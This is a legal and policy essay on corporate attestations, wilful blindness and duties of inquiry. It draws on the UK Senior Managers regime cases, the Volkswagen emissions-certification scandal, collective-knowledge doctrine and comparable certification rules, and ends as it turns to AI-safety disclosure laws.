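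The FCA decided to ban Staley and fine him £1.8 million for recklessly approving a misleading letter. In *Staley v FCA* (2025), the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulators' decisions, agreed that he had acted without integrity. It upheld the ban and cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

Staley's case did not depend on a rule about reasonable inquiry, because everything he had to check was in his own memory and emails. It shows that the regime can punish people who approve a false statement without signing it. This matters for attestations because the person who knows the most may be a reviewer of the draft rather than its signer. Staley's sanctions were also much heavier than Abarca's, partly because a lack of integrity is a more serious charge than a lack of care.

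### Few cases, all after something went wrong

In the regime's first five years, the FCA opened a few dozen investigations into senior managers, but only one ended in a fine, an earlier case against Staley, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. Cases have continued to come slowly. Critics conclude that executives have little to fear. Others complain that managers find out what "reasonable" means only after something has failed and the regulator is looking for someone to blame.

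Supporters reply that fines are a poor measure of a regime intended to change behaviour. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was improving individual conduct. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. Slightly stronger evidence comes from the Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, which received no responses arguing for a change to the accountability model, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The review also considered the regime an important restraint on firms that might otherwise treat fines as just another cost of growth.

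The regulators say they judge managers by what was reasonable at the time, not with hindsight. The PRA mostly did this in Abarca's case. The defects in the earlier services, the doubts about SABIS's suppliers and the caveats all existed before the migration. The PRA also asked whether his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses", which allows more than one acceptable choice.

Hindsight has more influence on which managers the regulators investigate. The PRA opened its investigation because the migration had failed. If Abarca had signed the same paragraph relying on the same letter and the platform had worked, almost certainly nobody would have fined him. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty weakly supported attestations is followed by a disaster and a fine the size of his. The expected fine for signing one is then about £4,000, less than two days' pay for someone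 on Abarca's income. Damage to a manager's career may be a much stronger deterrent, but that too usually depends on something going wrong. A regulator could reduce the role of luck by examining a random sample of attestations that haven't led to trouble.

### What the 2026 reforms change

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping managers individually accountable. The first round of rule changes came out in April 2026, in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) and the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026). Most of the FCA's changes took effect on 24 April, and others followed in July and September. The changes, which Simmons & Simmons called "tweaks", cover matters such as criminal record checks, temporary cover for absent managers and how firms keep their records of responsibilities up to date.

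The Financial Services and Markets Bill would make larger changes. It would remove from legislation the yearly certification of less senior staff and the detailed requirements for written statements of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators could then put whatever they thought necessary in their own rules. The Bill would also let them require only notification, rather than prior approval, for some senior appointments. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) makes clear that managers appointed this way would have the same obligations as those whom the regulators approve.

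The Bill moved from the House of Lords to the House of Commons on 15 September. UK Parliament's page on the *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) shows it was still in the Commons on 27 November, apparently at committee stage, so it was not yet law.

The regulators are already consulting on the rules that would follow. Their proposals of 22 October would end formal certification for about 139,000 people but keep the duty of responsibility and the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Responses are due by 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of that year. Simmons & Simmons sees a case for replacing regulatory approval with notification for one catch-all category of senior manager. Abarca held a post in that category, so someone in his position might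 in future start work without approval but would still have to take reasonable steps.

The reforms could still make the duty harder to enforce. A regulator has to show who was responsible for the activity that went wrong, and the statements of responsibilities are usually the best evidence of that. If the new rules allow vaguer statements, more managers will be able to argue that the failure happened in someone else's area. EconoTimes reports that the FCA acknowledges it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems.

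AI may strain the standard in a different way. As Simmons & Simmons explain, the Mills Review found that when an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it, it may be clear which manager is accountable, but that manager may struggle to show meaningful human control. A manager can question a subordinate about a decision but may learn little from questioning an opaque model. The review asked the FCA for more guidance on what counts as reasonable steps in such cases.

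### How the duty treats C, D and E

If the chemical plant's officer had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent and discover releases, C and D would both be in breach, and the authority could prove it from the stock figures alone. If the foreman testified, C could also face the more serious charge of acting without integrity, and perhaps a ban.

The authority therefore doesn't have to tell C and D apart before it acts, and can use any evidence of what they suspected to set the penalty. The PRA took this approach with Abarca, noting that it had not found him reckless when it calculated his fine. D might dispute how odd the figures looked at the time, but D's ignorance would not be a defence.

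The duty also covers an officer who arranged years earlier for laboratory results to go no further than a deputy, because the authority can treat the reporting arrangement itself as a failure to take reasonable steps. The US test for willful blindness probably doesn't cover that officer.

E inquired properly and should be safe. E's evidence was better than Abarca's, because Abarca had a supplier's expectations with some of the tests unfinished, while E had complete and specific records that a technician had skilfully doctored. Still, once the release is known, someone will suggest another check E could have made, such as sending a water sample to an outside laboratory. A fair authority would ask whether competent officers at similar plants were doing that before the release. If few were, E's failure to do it was not unreasonable, even if the check would have uncovered the fraud.

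## Knowledge spread across a company: Volkswagen's emissions certifications

Two people at the plant deceived E about a single release, but at Volkswagen, engineers and managers knew for about nine years that the company's American diesel cars used software to cheat on emissions tests. Employees kept filing signed certification applications that left this out, and the people who understood the software were often far from the office that filed them.

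### How a carmaker obtains a certificate

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The carmaker applies separately for each model year and each group of vehicles that it tests together. Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes the process. An authorised representative signs the application, which includes the results of a standard laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants.

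The application must also describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature and uses it to adjust the emissions controls. Such devices are often legitimate, because briefly weakening the controls may be necessary to prevent engine damage. But a device that weakens the controls in ordinary driving without an accepted reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates through a parallel process.

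Volkswagen developed the engines in Germany, but an office of its American subsidiary in Auburn Hills, Michigan, prepared the certification applications. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2017) alleges that managers in Germany "caused" an unnamed employee of the subsidiary to submit them. Prosecutors didn't need to show that the employee knew about the cheating, because they charged the managers with causing the false filing.

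Each application came with a signed statement that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", the cars' emissions devices would not cause pollution that endangered public health, except as the standards allowed. The statement ended with a declaration, with no qualifier, that the vehicles had been tested in accordance with good engineering practice.

Unlike the knowledge qualifier in Section 302, this one refers to what the Volkswagen Group believed rather than what the signer believed. If the Group's information includes what its engineers in Germany knew, the statement was false even if the signer had never heard of the software, though such a signer would not have been lying. The statement did not require anyone to ask the engineers, and it did not mention defeat devices. The software belonged in the technical list of auxiliary devices, but a signer without access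 to the engine code could hardly have noticed that something was missing from that list.

### Who knew about the software

In the official test, a car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds, and Volkswagen's software recognised that pattern. During a test, the emissions controls worked well enough for the car to pass. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US standards allowed. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

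The evidence about who knew varies in strength. Volkswagen admitted the facts in its plea agreement, which identifies managers only by letters, and all of them ranked below the company's top management board. In his own plea agreement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the plea agreement* (2016), the engineer James Liang admitted his part. Most of the evidence about the board comes from an indictment, which is only an accusation.

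| When | Who learned of it | How | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Liang and other diesel engineers | They designed the software | Liang and the company admitted it |
| November 2006 | The head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand | Employees explained the software at a meeting | The company admitted it |
| October 2007 | The next head of engine development | A heated meeting about the project | The company admitted it |
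| July 2012 | A later head of engine development, and a product safety manager | Engineers suspected that the software was causing parts to fail | The company admitted it |
| Spring 2014 | Oliver Schmidt, head of the Auburn Hills office | He learned of a study that found high emissions on the road | Prosecutors alleged it, and he later pleaded guilty to conspiracy |
| May 2014 | Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive | He received a memo about the study | Prosecutors allege it, and he denies wrongdoing |
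| July 2015 | Winterkorn and other senior managers | Employees gave a slide presentation | The company admitted that it briefed managers below the board, and prosecutors allege the rest |

Warnings at Volkswagen reached at least as far as the heads of department. In 2006 junior engineers objected to the software, and their supervisors backed them and took the matter to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told the people at the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. The manager overruled a warning that had arrived intact, whereas at the kitchen-equipment company each layer softened the warning until nothing was left. Volkswagen engineers raised concerns again in 2007 and around 2013.

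Managers then tried to stop the knowledge from spreading. After the 2012 meetings, both managers told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software. According to the 2017 indictment, a department head had written in 2007 about slides describing the software, "we shall please never present this anywhere". People who worked on the software called it the "acoustic function" or "switch logic", names that did not reveal what it did.

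Knowledge is compartmentalised when one part of an organisation has facts that other parts lack. This can happen innocently, because large companies divide up their work, or deliberately. Schmidt's emails, as quoted in the indictment, suggest that it was deliberate at Volkswagen. In April 2014 he wrote that only his office within the American subsidiary knew about the road study, and "we want to keep it that way". In August 2015 he reported that a manager had said a colleague should not attend a meeting with CARB "so he would not have to consciously lie". A regulator who meets only the people a company chooses to send may therefore never meet the person who would tell the truth.

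### How the regulators found out

Researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Volkswagen employees learned the results in March 2014. Two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, had emitted far more nitrogen oxide than the laboratory limit allowed.

CARB spent more than a year asking increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that they knew did not address the real cause. US regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, Volkswagen employees met CARB with a script that their managers had approved. One employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated emissions differently during a test. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

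An outside measurement showed that something was wrong, and the signed applications played no part in the discovery. The threat to withhold certificates then gave Volkswagen more to lose from further evasion, but even then the regulators got an explanation only because one employee disobeyed instructions.

Asking a specific question didn't always get a true answer either. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve a larger engine, developed by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, until Audi confirmed that the engine didn't have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB that it didn't on 24 March, and CARB approved the engine the next day. Volkswagen publicly denied in early November that the engine contained any forbidden software, and about two weeks later Audi told the EPA about three undisclosed devices, one of which it conceded was a defeat device. Whoever wrote Volkswagen's denial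 may have believed it, which would be a good example of compartmentalised knowledge, but the plea agreement doesn't establish whether they did.

### What Winterkorn is accused of knowing

The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) bases its case against Winterkorn mainly on a memo and a meeting. In the memo, written in May 2014, a senior product safety manager warned that Volkswagen could not give the authorities "a thorough explanation" of the high emissions, and that they would probably check for software that recognised a test. Volkswagen said in 2016 that the memo had been in Winterkorn's weekend mail, and that there was no record of whether he had read it.

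The quoted part of the memo almost discloses that the software exists. If Winterkorn read it and asked nothing, he was in much the same position as C. If he didn't read it because he had so much mail, he was at worst careless. Investigators can usually prove that a document reached someone's desk but not what the person understood from it, which limits the value of written warnings as evidence.

The allegation about the meeting on 27 July 2015 is far more serious. According to the 2018 indictment, employees used slides to show Winterkorn how Volkswagen was deceiving US regulators, what it had and hadn't told them, and what might happen if they caught it. He allegedly agreed to seek approval for the 2016 models through "partial disclosures" that would not mention the software in older cars. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud*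 (2018) says people at the company called this the "damage table meeting". If the account is accurate, Winterkorn had A's knowledge, although he did not sign the applications.

Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* shows that they brought the separate charges over false applications only against other managers. Even on the prosecutors' account, therefore, a law that punished only the signer of a false attestation would not have covered him.

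No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Winterkorn lives in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. German prosecutors charged him with fraud and market manipulation, and his trial opened in Braunschweig in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the court suspended it within weeks because he had been in hospital after an accident at home. In July 2025 the court "provisionally terminated" the case on health grounds, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). The case could resume if he recovers, but according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2* (2025), it was completely open whether the proceedings could ever be finished. Winterkorn has described himself as an innocent victim of his employees.

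Volkswagen's own claim against Winterkorn was easier to establish. In 2021 its supervisory board concluded that, from 27 July 2015, he had failed to investigate the software promptly and fully and to ensure that US authorities got truthful answers. He denied breaching his duties but agreed to pay €11.2 million, and insurers agreed to pay about €270 million to settle claims over the scandal. Some shareholders challenged the arrangement, and in September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered a lower court to reconsider part of the dispute.

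The civil claim and the criminal charges concern the same meeting. To convict Winterkorn, prosecutors must show that he understood the deception and joined it. In its civil claim, Volkswagen needed to show only that a careful chief executive who heard the same things would have started an investigation. A duty of inquiry is useful even against someone who may have known everything, because it still applies if no one can prove what he knew.

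### Convictions and settlements

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) announced a further $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The obstruction charge concerned documents that employees had destroyed as the company prepared to confess. IAV, an engineering supplier that had helped design the software, agreed to pay $35 million.

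Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty in the United States, and the same judge sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and Schmidt to 84. Liang had worked on the software from the start, and in March 2007 he attended meetings where colleagues described the engine to the EPA and CARB without mentioning the software. He moved to the American subsidiary in 2008 and helped with certification. At least one person involved in certification therefore knew about the software, whether or not the person who submitted the forms did.

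In May 2025 the Braunschweig court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. A former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, and a former head of drivetrain electronics received two years and seven months. A former development chief of the Volkswagen brand received a suspended sentence of fifteen months, and a former department head received a suspended sentence of twenty-two months. The convictions were not final when the court announced them.

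The trial took almost four years and did not produce an agreed account of who was responsible. heise online's *Emissions fraud* (2025) reports that the engineers said their superiors had forced the manipulation on them despite their objections, while managers said they had only asked for "problems" to be solved and never for an illegal solution. The presiding judge thought some witnesses had deliberately given false or vague evidence because they were involved themselves. According to dpa-AFX's *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*, he said one of them had "shamelessly lied" to the court.

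These disputes continue. The last large fraud trial in Braunschweig, with six defendants, began in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Landgericht Braunschweig* (2026) counted it as the fifth and saw no end to the court cases. Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* reported that responsibility had still not been settled more than eleven years after Volkswagen's confession.

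Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, is the most senior person convicted so far. In 2023 a Munich court convicted him of fraud by omission, gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. His case concerned cars that Audi kept selling in Europe after the American scandal broke. Stadler said through his lawyer that he had not known the cars contained illegal software, but had seen that this was possible and accepted it. That was enough to establish conditional intent under German law. He appealed despite this confession. An American prosecutor with the same confession would have had much more trouble under a law like Section 906, because Stadler had described C's state of mind, not A's.

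### Collective knowledge

Suppose the plant's purchasing clerk knows that 100 tonnes of the banned chemical arrived this year. An engineer knows that the process can use at most 60 tonnes, and a storekeeper knows that none is left. Anyone who had all three figures would ask where the other 40 tonnes went. But the three employees never share their figures with each other, and the officer who signs the attestation has none of them.

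Under the theory of collective knowledge, the company knows all three facts, because a company knows the sum of what its employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the court fined it $1.24 million.

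The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the conviction. It reasoned that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing their work into small parts. If employees' knowledge could not be combined, a bank could avoid the law by making sure that no employee understood a whole transaction. The crime also required willfulness. For that, the court relied on evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its reporting duties and that some staff had ignored warning signs, not on adding up innocent employees. Critics therefore read the case as closer to willful blindness by an organisation than to a pure theory of collective knowledge.

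Other courts have rejected the theory for fraud. The technology contractor SAIC had assured the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest, although it had business ties with companies that could profit from its advice. The trial judge let jurors combine what different employees knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the False Claims Act verdict, because the government could not prove guilty knowledge by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". In securities cases, the Fifth Circuit looks at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a statement.

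The objection behind these rulings is that fraud involves a decision to deceive, and nobody at the chemical plant has made one. This seems right, but it gives companies a reason to keep the clerk, the engineer and the storekeeper apart. Posner suggested a partial answer in a 2008 securities case. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, a court could infer that someone senior enough to stop the announcement must have known it was false, even without identifying that person. His approach works for enormous falsehoods but would not help with a discrepancy as small as the 40 missing tonnes.

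Even where courts accept collective knowledge, they can use it to convict only the company. The plant officer did not know the three figures. Treating the officer as if he or she had known them would amount to strict liability, which would also cover E, whose technician and foreman certainly knew the truth. Fining the company may still help, because it gives the company a reason to bring the figures together next year.

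A law can also deal with the problem by punishing bad organisation directly. In 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion for failing to supervise its engine development department properly, without having to prove that the company "knew" anything. This also avoided a limit of German criminal law, which applies to people and not to companies. For an attestation, the equivalent question is whether anyone was responsible for comparing the three figures, which is much easier to establish than what the company as a whole believed.

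### Was the problem ignorance or lying?

Prosecutors did not need the theory of collective knowledge in the Volkswagen case. Under US law, a company is responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, and Volkswagen accepted this in its plea. Several employees each knew the whole truth. Nobody had to combine what an engineer knew about the software with what a lawyer knew about the rules, because the engineers designed the software to get around the rules.

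One could therefore argue that we can learn little about attestations from the Volkswagen case, because senior people knew enough and lied. One of the managers who hid the software ran a department of about 10,000 people. Managers who would approve a false script for a meeting with CARB would presumably have signed a false form as well, so better wording would only have made their lie more explicit.

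This is mostly convincing, at least for the department heads. Removing the qualifier from Volkswagen's statement would have made almost no difference, since the statement was already false given what the Group itself knew. But the choice of signer could still have mattered. The engineers who objected in 2006 had no reason to contact the EPA, and their names were not on anything. If the EPA had required the people who wrote the engine software to sign the list of auxiliary devices and submit it directly, each objector would have had to lie personally or refuse.

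Some signers would have lied. Liang sat through two meetings with regulators and said nothing. Others might have refused, since many people raised concerns internally and one employee eventually told CARB the truth against orders. The managers would have needed every signer to cooperate every year. If ten engineers had to sign and each independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 65%. Colleagues on the same team are not independent, and managers could have picked compliant signers, so the true figure might be much lower. A refusal would still probably have been more likely than when a single employee in Michigan submitted the form.

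The plea agreement, by contrast, placed the duty to certify on Volkswagen's top executives. Near the end of the agreement's term, the chief executive and finance chief had to certify that the company had reported any evidence or allegation of further emissions offences in the United States, as the agreement required. The certification counted as a statement to the government under the general federal law on false statements. That law punishes only knowing and willful lies, so it has the same gap as Section 906.

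## Attestations that describe an inquiry instead of a belief

A law that punishes only knowing lies can still cover a careless officer if the statement describes what the officer did before signing, because every officer knows what they did. Suppose the plant officer has to sign this: "I compared the amount of the banned chemical we bought this year with the amount the process can use. I read every laboratory result up to today, and I asked the foreman about leaks. I found no sign of a release."

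A is lying in the attestation's last sentence. B is lying about the laboratory results, because B told the laboratory to hold them back. C never telephoned the laboratory and D never compared the figures, and both know it, so neither can sign truthfully. E made all of these inquiries and can sign truthfully. The officer who arranged in 2020 for results to stop at a deputy's desk can no longer sign truthfully without reading them.

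This works only if the statement is specific. Many laws only require the signer to declare a "reasonable inquiry", and D might sincerely think that glancing at a summary was reasonable. According to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, people who sell flats in New York housing co-operatives swear both to a fact, that they have read the entire offering plan, and to a judgment, that they have "exercised due diligence".

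### Five legal texts compared

| Law | Who signs | Inquiry behind the statement | Record | Can the signer report exceptions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 (US court papers) | The lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer | "An inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" | None | Yes, by marking a claim as one that needs more investigation |
| US Clean Air Act operating permits | A "responsible official", usually a senior manager | "Reasonable inquiry" | Monitoring data, for five years | Yes, the yearly certification identifies departures from the permit |
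| US water permits | A senior officer or plant manager, or a delegate for routine reports | Questions to the people who manage the data system or gather the data | Monitoring data, for at least three years | Yes, the reports include measurements above the limit |
| Section 418, UK Companies Act 2006 | The board, on behalf of each director | Enquiries of fellow directors and auditors, and any other steps a careful director would take | None specified | No, but a director can first give the auditor the missing information |
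| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security | "Data and documentation" sufficient to show compliance | All supporting records, for five years | Yes, by filing an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead |

Before 1983, a lawyer could satisfy Rule 11 by reading a court paper and honestly believing that it had good grounds. The 1983 amendment added a duty to inquire, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991) that judges must apply an objective standard. Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch copiers. It sued Chromatic, a rival, after apparently finding ten of these entries in Chromatic's directory. The judge's clerk spent an hour calling the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries were accurate. Business Guides had to pay about $13,900,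 although it seems to have believed its own claim. D would fare roughly the same way under Rule 11.

### Air, water and waste permits

For air permits, Washington State Legislature's *WAC 173-401-520* (1993), which follows the federal rule, requires a responsible official to certify each document on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". The federal rule on plans for chemical accidents uses similar words. However, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Who should sign the certification statement?*, the agency had no regulation specifying who must sign as of 2021.

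The water permit wording, in eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, is better because it identifies the people the signer has to ask. The signer certifies "based on my inquiry of the person or persons who manage the system", or of those directly responsible for gathering the information. An investigator can then ask those people whether the signer asked them anything. The signer also certifies that staff prepared the document under his or her supervision, using a system designed to ensure that qualified people gather the data.

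The water rule also limits who can sign. A plant manager may sign a permit application only if they have the authority to run the plant and can ensure that it has systems for gathering complete and accurate information. A senior officer can delegate the signing of routine reports, but only in writing and to someone with overall responsibility for the plant or for environmental matters. The permitting authority gets a copy of the delegation, so an officer can't hand the signing to a junior employee without the authority knowing.

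The water certification still ends with "to the best of my knowledge and belief". This qualifier weakens the certification less than it would on its own, because the signer has already stated without qualification that they made inquiries. Hazardous waste permits use the same wording. One streamlined type of waste permit has a stronger version, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *What are the certification requirements?* (2025). That version requires the signer to have "personally examined" an audit of the site and questioned the people who carried it out.

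Knowingly false statements can lead to prison under the air and water laws, but prosecutors may not need to rely on the certification. Tonawanda Coke, a plant near Buffalo, New York, vented gas through a pressure relief valve that its air permit didn't mention. Before a 2009 inspection, its environmental manager, Mark Kamholz, told a colleague to conceal the venting. In 2013 a jury convicted the company and Kamholz. The air pollution charges were about the emissions themselves, and the jury also found Kamholz guilty of obstructing justice. The company had to pay a $12.5 million fine and $12.2 million for community projects, and Kamholz received a year in prison.

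### Two statements from British directors

Section 418 (*Contents of directors' report*) requires the report to include a statement of belief and a statement about an inquiry. The report must state that, "so far as the director is aware", there is no relevant information that the company's auditor doesn't have. It must also state that each director has taken "all the steps that he ought to have taken as a director" to find any such information and make sure the auditor has it.

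Because of the second statement, a director who stayed ignorant by asking nobody has approved a false report. A director commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if they know that the statement is false, or are reckless about whether it is, and fail to take reasonable steps to stop the board approving the report. The offence therefore covers directors who let a colleague sign. In a similar case about a plant, A, B and C would probably be guilty. D would be guilty only if D realised that the steps might have been inadequate. A director who asked nothing at all probably would have realised this, but one who asked the wrong questions is less likely to have.

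Prosecutions under section 418 appear to be rare. Kingsley Napley's *Falling Foul of False Filings* (2018) reports that Companies House believed Kevin Brewer was the first director prosecuted even under section 1112, a neighbouring offence that covers false filings at the companies registry. Brewer had registered a company in the name of the business secretary, Vince Cable, to show how easy it was to file false information, and had written to ministers to explain what he had done. He had to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs. Dishonest directors presumably don't report themselves, so his prosecution is weak evidence of strong enforcement.

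In January 2026 the government dropped its bill to create a new regulator with powers over auditors and company directors, according to Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026).

### New York drops the qualifier

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. Its cybersecurity rule took effect in 2017. In NYDFS's original *Certification of Compliance*, a senior officer or the board stated that they had reviewed documents "as necessary" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the company's cybersecurity programme complied with the rule. The signer decided which documents were necessary, so the statement required very little inquiry.

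NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) replaced this form. Each April, a company must now certify that it "materially complied" during the previous year, based on evidence sufficient to "accurately determine and demonstrate" this. Otherwise it must file an acknowledgment that lists every section it materially breached, describes how serious the breaches were, and either gives a timetable for fixing them or confirms that it already has. An officer who finds a problem in March can therefore still file lawfully.

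Some companies had asked to choose between the two signers. According to Levine's *Reading the Fine Print*, NYDFS refused because it wanted both the head of the business and the head of security involved. Requiring both signatures makes it harder for a chief executive to stay ignorant while a subordinate carries the risk, and it gives the head of security some leverage.

The word "materially" weakens the rule a little. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that a company that has violated the rule may still be able to certify material compliance. Some tolerance is probably necessary, because hardly any large company could truthfully certify a year of perfect compliance. But two honest officers with the same evidence could disagree about whether a gap was material.

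NYDFS already punished false certifications under the old wording. In 2021 National Securities, a brokerage that also sold insurance, paid $3 million after NYDFS found that it had falsely certified its compliance for 2019. The firm had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the vision insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million after an attacker broke into a mailbox whose password nine employees shared. NYDFS concluded that several years of EyeMed's certifications were improper, partly because the company had never done an adequate risk assessment.

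Both companies paid settlements despite the old qualifier, but the people who signed did not pay, and because the cases settled, no court decided what the qualifier meant. Under the 2023 rule, NYDFS considers whether a violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate when it sets the penalty, but it doesn't have to prove any of these to find a violation.

More recent settlements are about the underlying security failures. In November 2026 Rocket Mortgage agreed to pay $2 million and another lender, Mr. Cooper, $4.75 million. Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m* lists the provisions involved, and the certification requirement is not among them. Rocket had suffered seven email break-ins between 2019 and 2021, and NYDFS learned of six only during an examination in October 2021. Although the annual certifications were on the old form, they had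 not revealed those six.

### Does a duty of inquiry just produce paperwork?

Critics say that when a law requires evidence of an inquiry, companies buy the evidence. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in 2003 that compliance programmes are often window dressing, and that lawyers and consultants benefit from selling them. The New York rule has created a market for such evidence. ComplianceForge's *DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance* advertises a documented record that "protects the executives who sign it". At TSB, the board received 972 pages before the migration but didn't see the supplier's letter that mattered.

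Checklists are a milder version of the same thing. Big I New York's *Cyber reg FAQs*, written for small insurance agencies, directs them to a list of yes-or-no questions. An agency that answers yes to all of them files the certification, and any other agency files the acknowledgment. This seems fine for a small office, because someone has to look at each requirement and a single "no" rules out the certification. It would work much worse at a large company, where the person ticking the box may not know whether the answer is true.

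With a fixed list, a dishonest employee also knows which records to falsify. E's technician knew that E would look at the stock figures and the laboratory results. The authority could make falsification harder by requiring signers to choose one further check each year and describe what they found. That description would also be harder to copy from last year's file.

Rule 11 shows another drawback. After 1983 judges had to punish every violation they found, and lawyers began to accuse each other of inadequate inquiry as a tactic. Critics also thought the rule discouraged civil rights claims, where the defendant often holds the evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* describes the official study that followed these complaints. About four in five of the federal judges surveyed thought the rule's overall effect was positive, but judges don't pay to defend against these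 accusations. A 1993 revision made sanctions optional and gave the accused side 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged filing.

The British government plans to abolish the directors' report to cut paperwork, but it wants to keep the section 418 statement. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Annex A* would move the statement to just above the directors' signature on the balance sheet. The government says the statement is important in "focusing the minds of directors", but it doesn't cite evidence for this. A wider consultation on company reporting closed on 30 November 2026, so the details could still change.

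### Whether signing changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that signatures make people honest has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more truthful when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published several new experiments, including one with more than 1,200 participants that closely repeated an original experiment, and found no such effect. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the 2012 paper's data from a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper.

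That paper was about where to put a signature, so its retraction doesn't show that signing is useless. In 2024 Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants, who could make money by under-reporting their income in a tax game. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no clear effect. Wording seems to matter, but neither experts nor lay people could predict which oaths would work best. An authority would do better to test several versions of an attestation than to rely on its drafters' judgment.

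These participants knew their own income and only had to decide whether to lie about it, while there is much less evidence about people who, like officers C and D, have to decide whether to find something out. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou found in 2006 that American companies' accounts became more cautious after Sarbanes-Oxley required certifications, but much else changed at the same time. In a survey published in 1992, many lawyers said that Rule 11 had led them to check more before filing. That extra checking is closer to what an inquiry-based attestation is meant to produce, though lawyers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as careful.

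### What the stronger examples have in common

The water and New York rules require a signature from someone who has power over the sources of information. New York also requires one from the person most likely to understand those sources. Both rules make delegation difficult or visible, whereas the rule on accident plans lets the company choose who signs.

The better texts also separate what the signer did from what the signer concluded. Section 418 uses two statements, and the water certification names the people the signer must question. "Reasonable inquiry" in the air rule is weaker because it combines the fact that the signer inquired with the judgment that the inquiry was reasonable. The phrase is still useful as a backstop, since no list of specific checks will cover every way a plant can leak.

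New York's rule and the two pollution rules let an honest signer report a failure. Without that option, an officer who finds a problem just before the deadline has to either refuse to sign, and perhaps lose the job, or sign something false. But companies won't file an acknowledgment unless it leaves them better off than a false certification would. If NYDFS fined every company that filed one, it would soon receive mostly certifications, some of them false.

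Finally, New York requires companies to keep the evidence behind the statement for five years and produce it on request, so an examiner can ask for it even when nothing has gone wrong. Section 418 does not require such a file, so a director who made no inquiries is unlikely to be found out unless the company fails.

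## What AI laws ask developers to state, and who inside them would know

New York's cybersecurity rule requires two senior people to sign for their company every year. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that require developers to publish a great deal about safety, but these laws don't require anyone inside the company to sign for it. They do forbid false statements, and even a careless one can break the law, which makes them stricter than Section 906 in that respect.

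### What developers have to state

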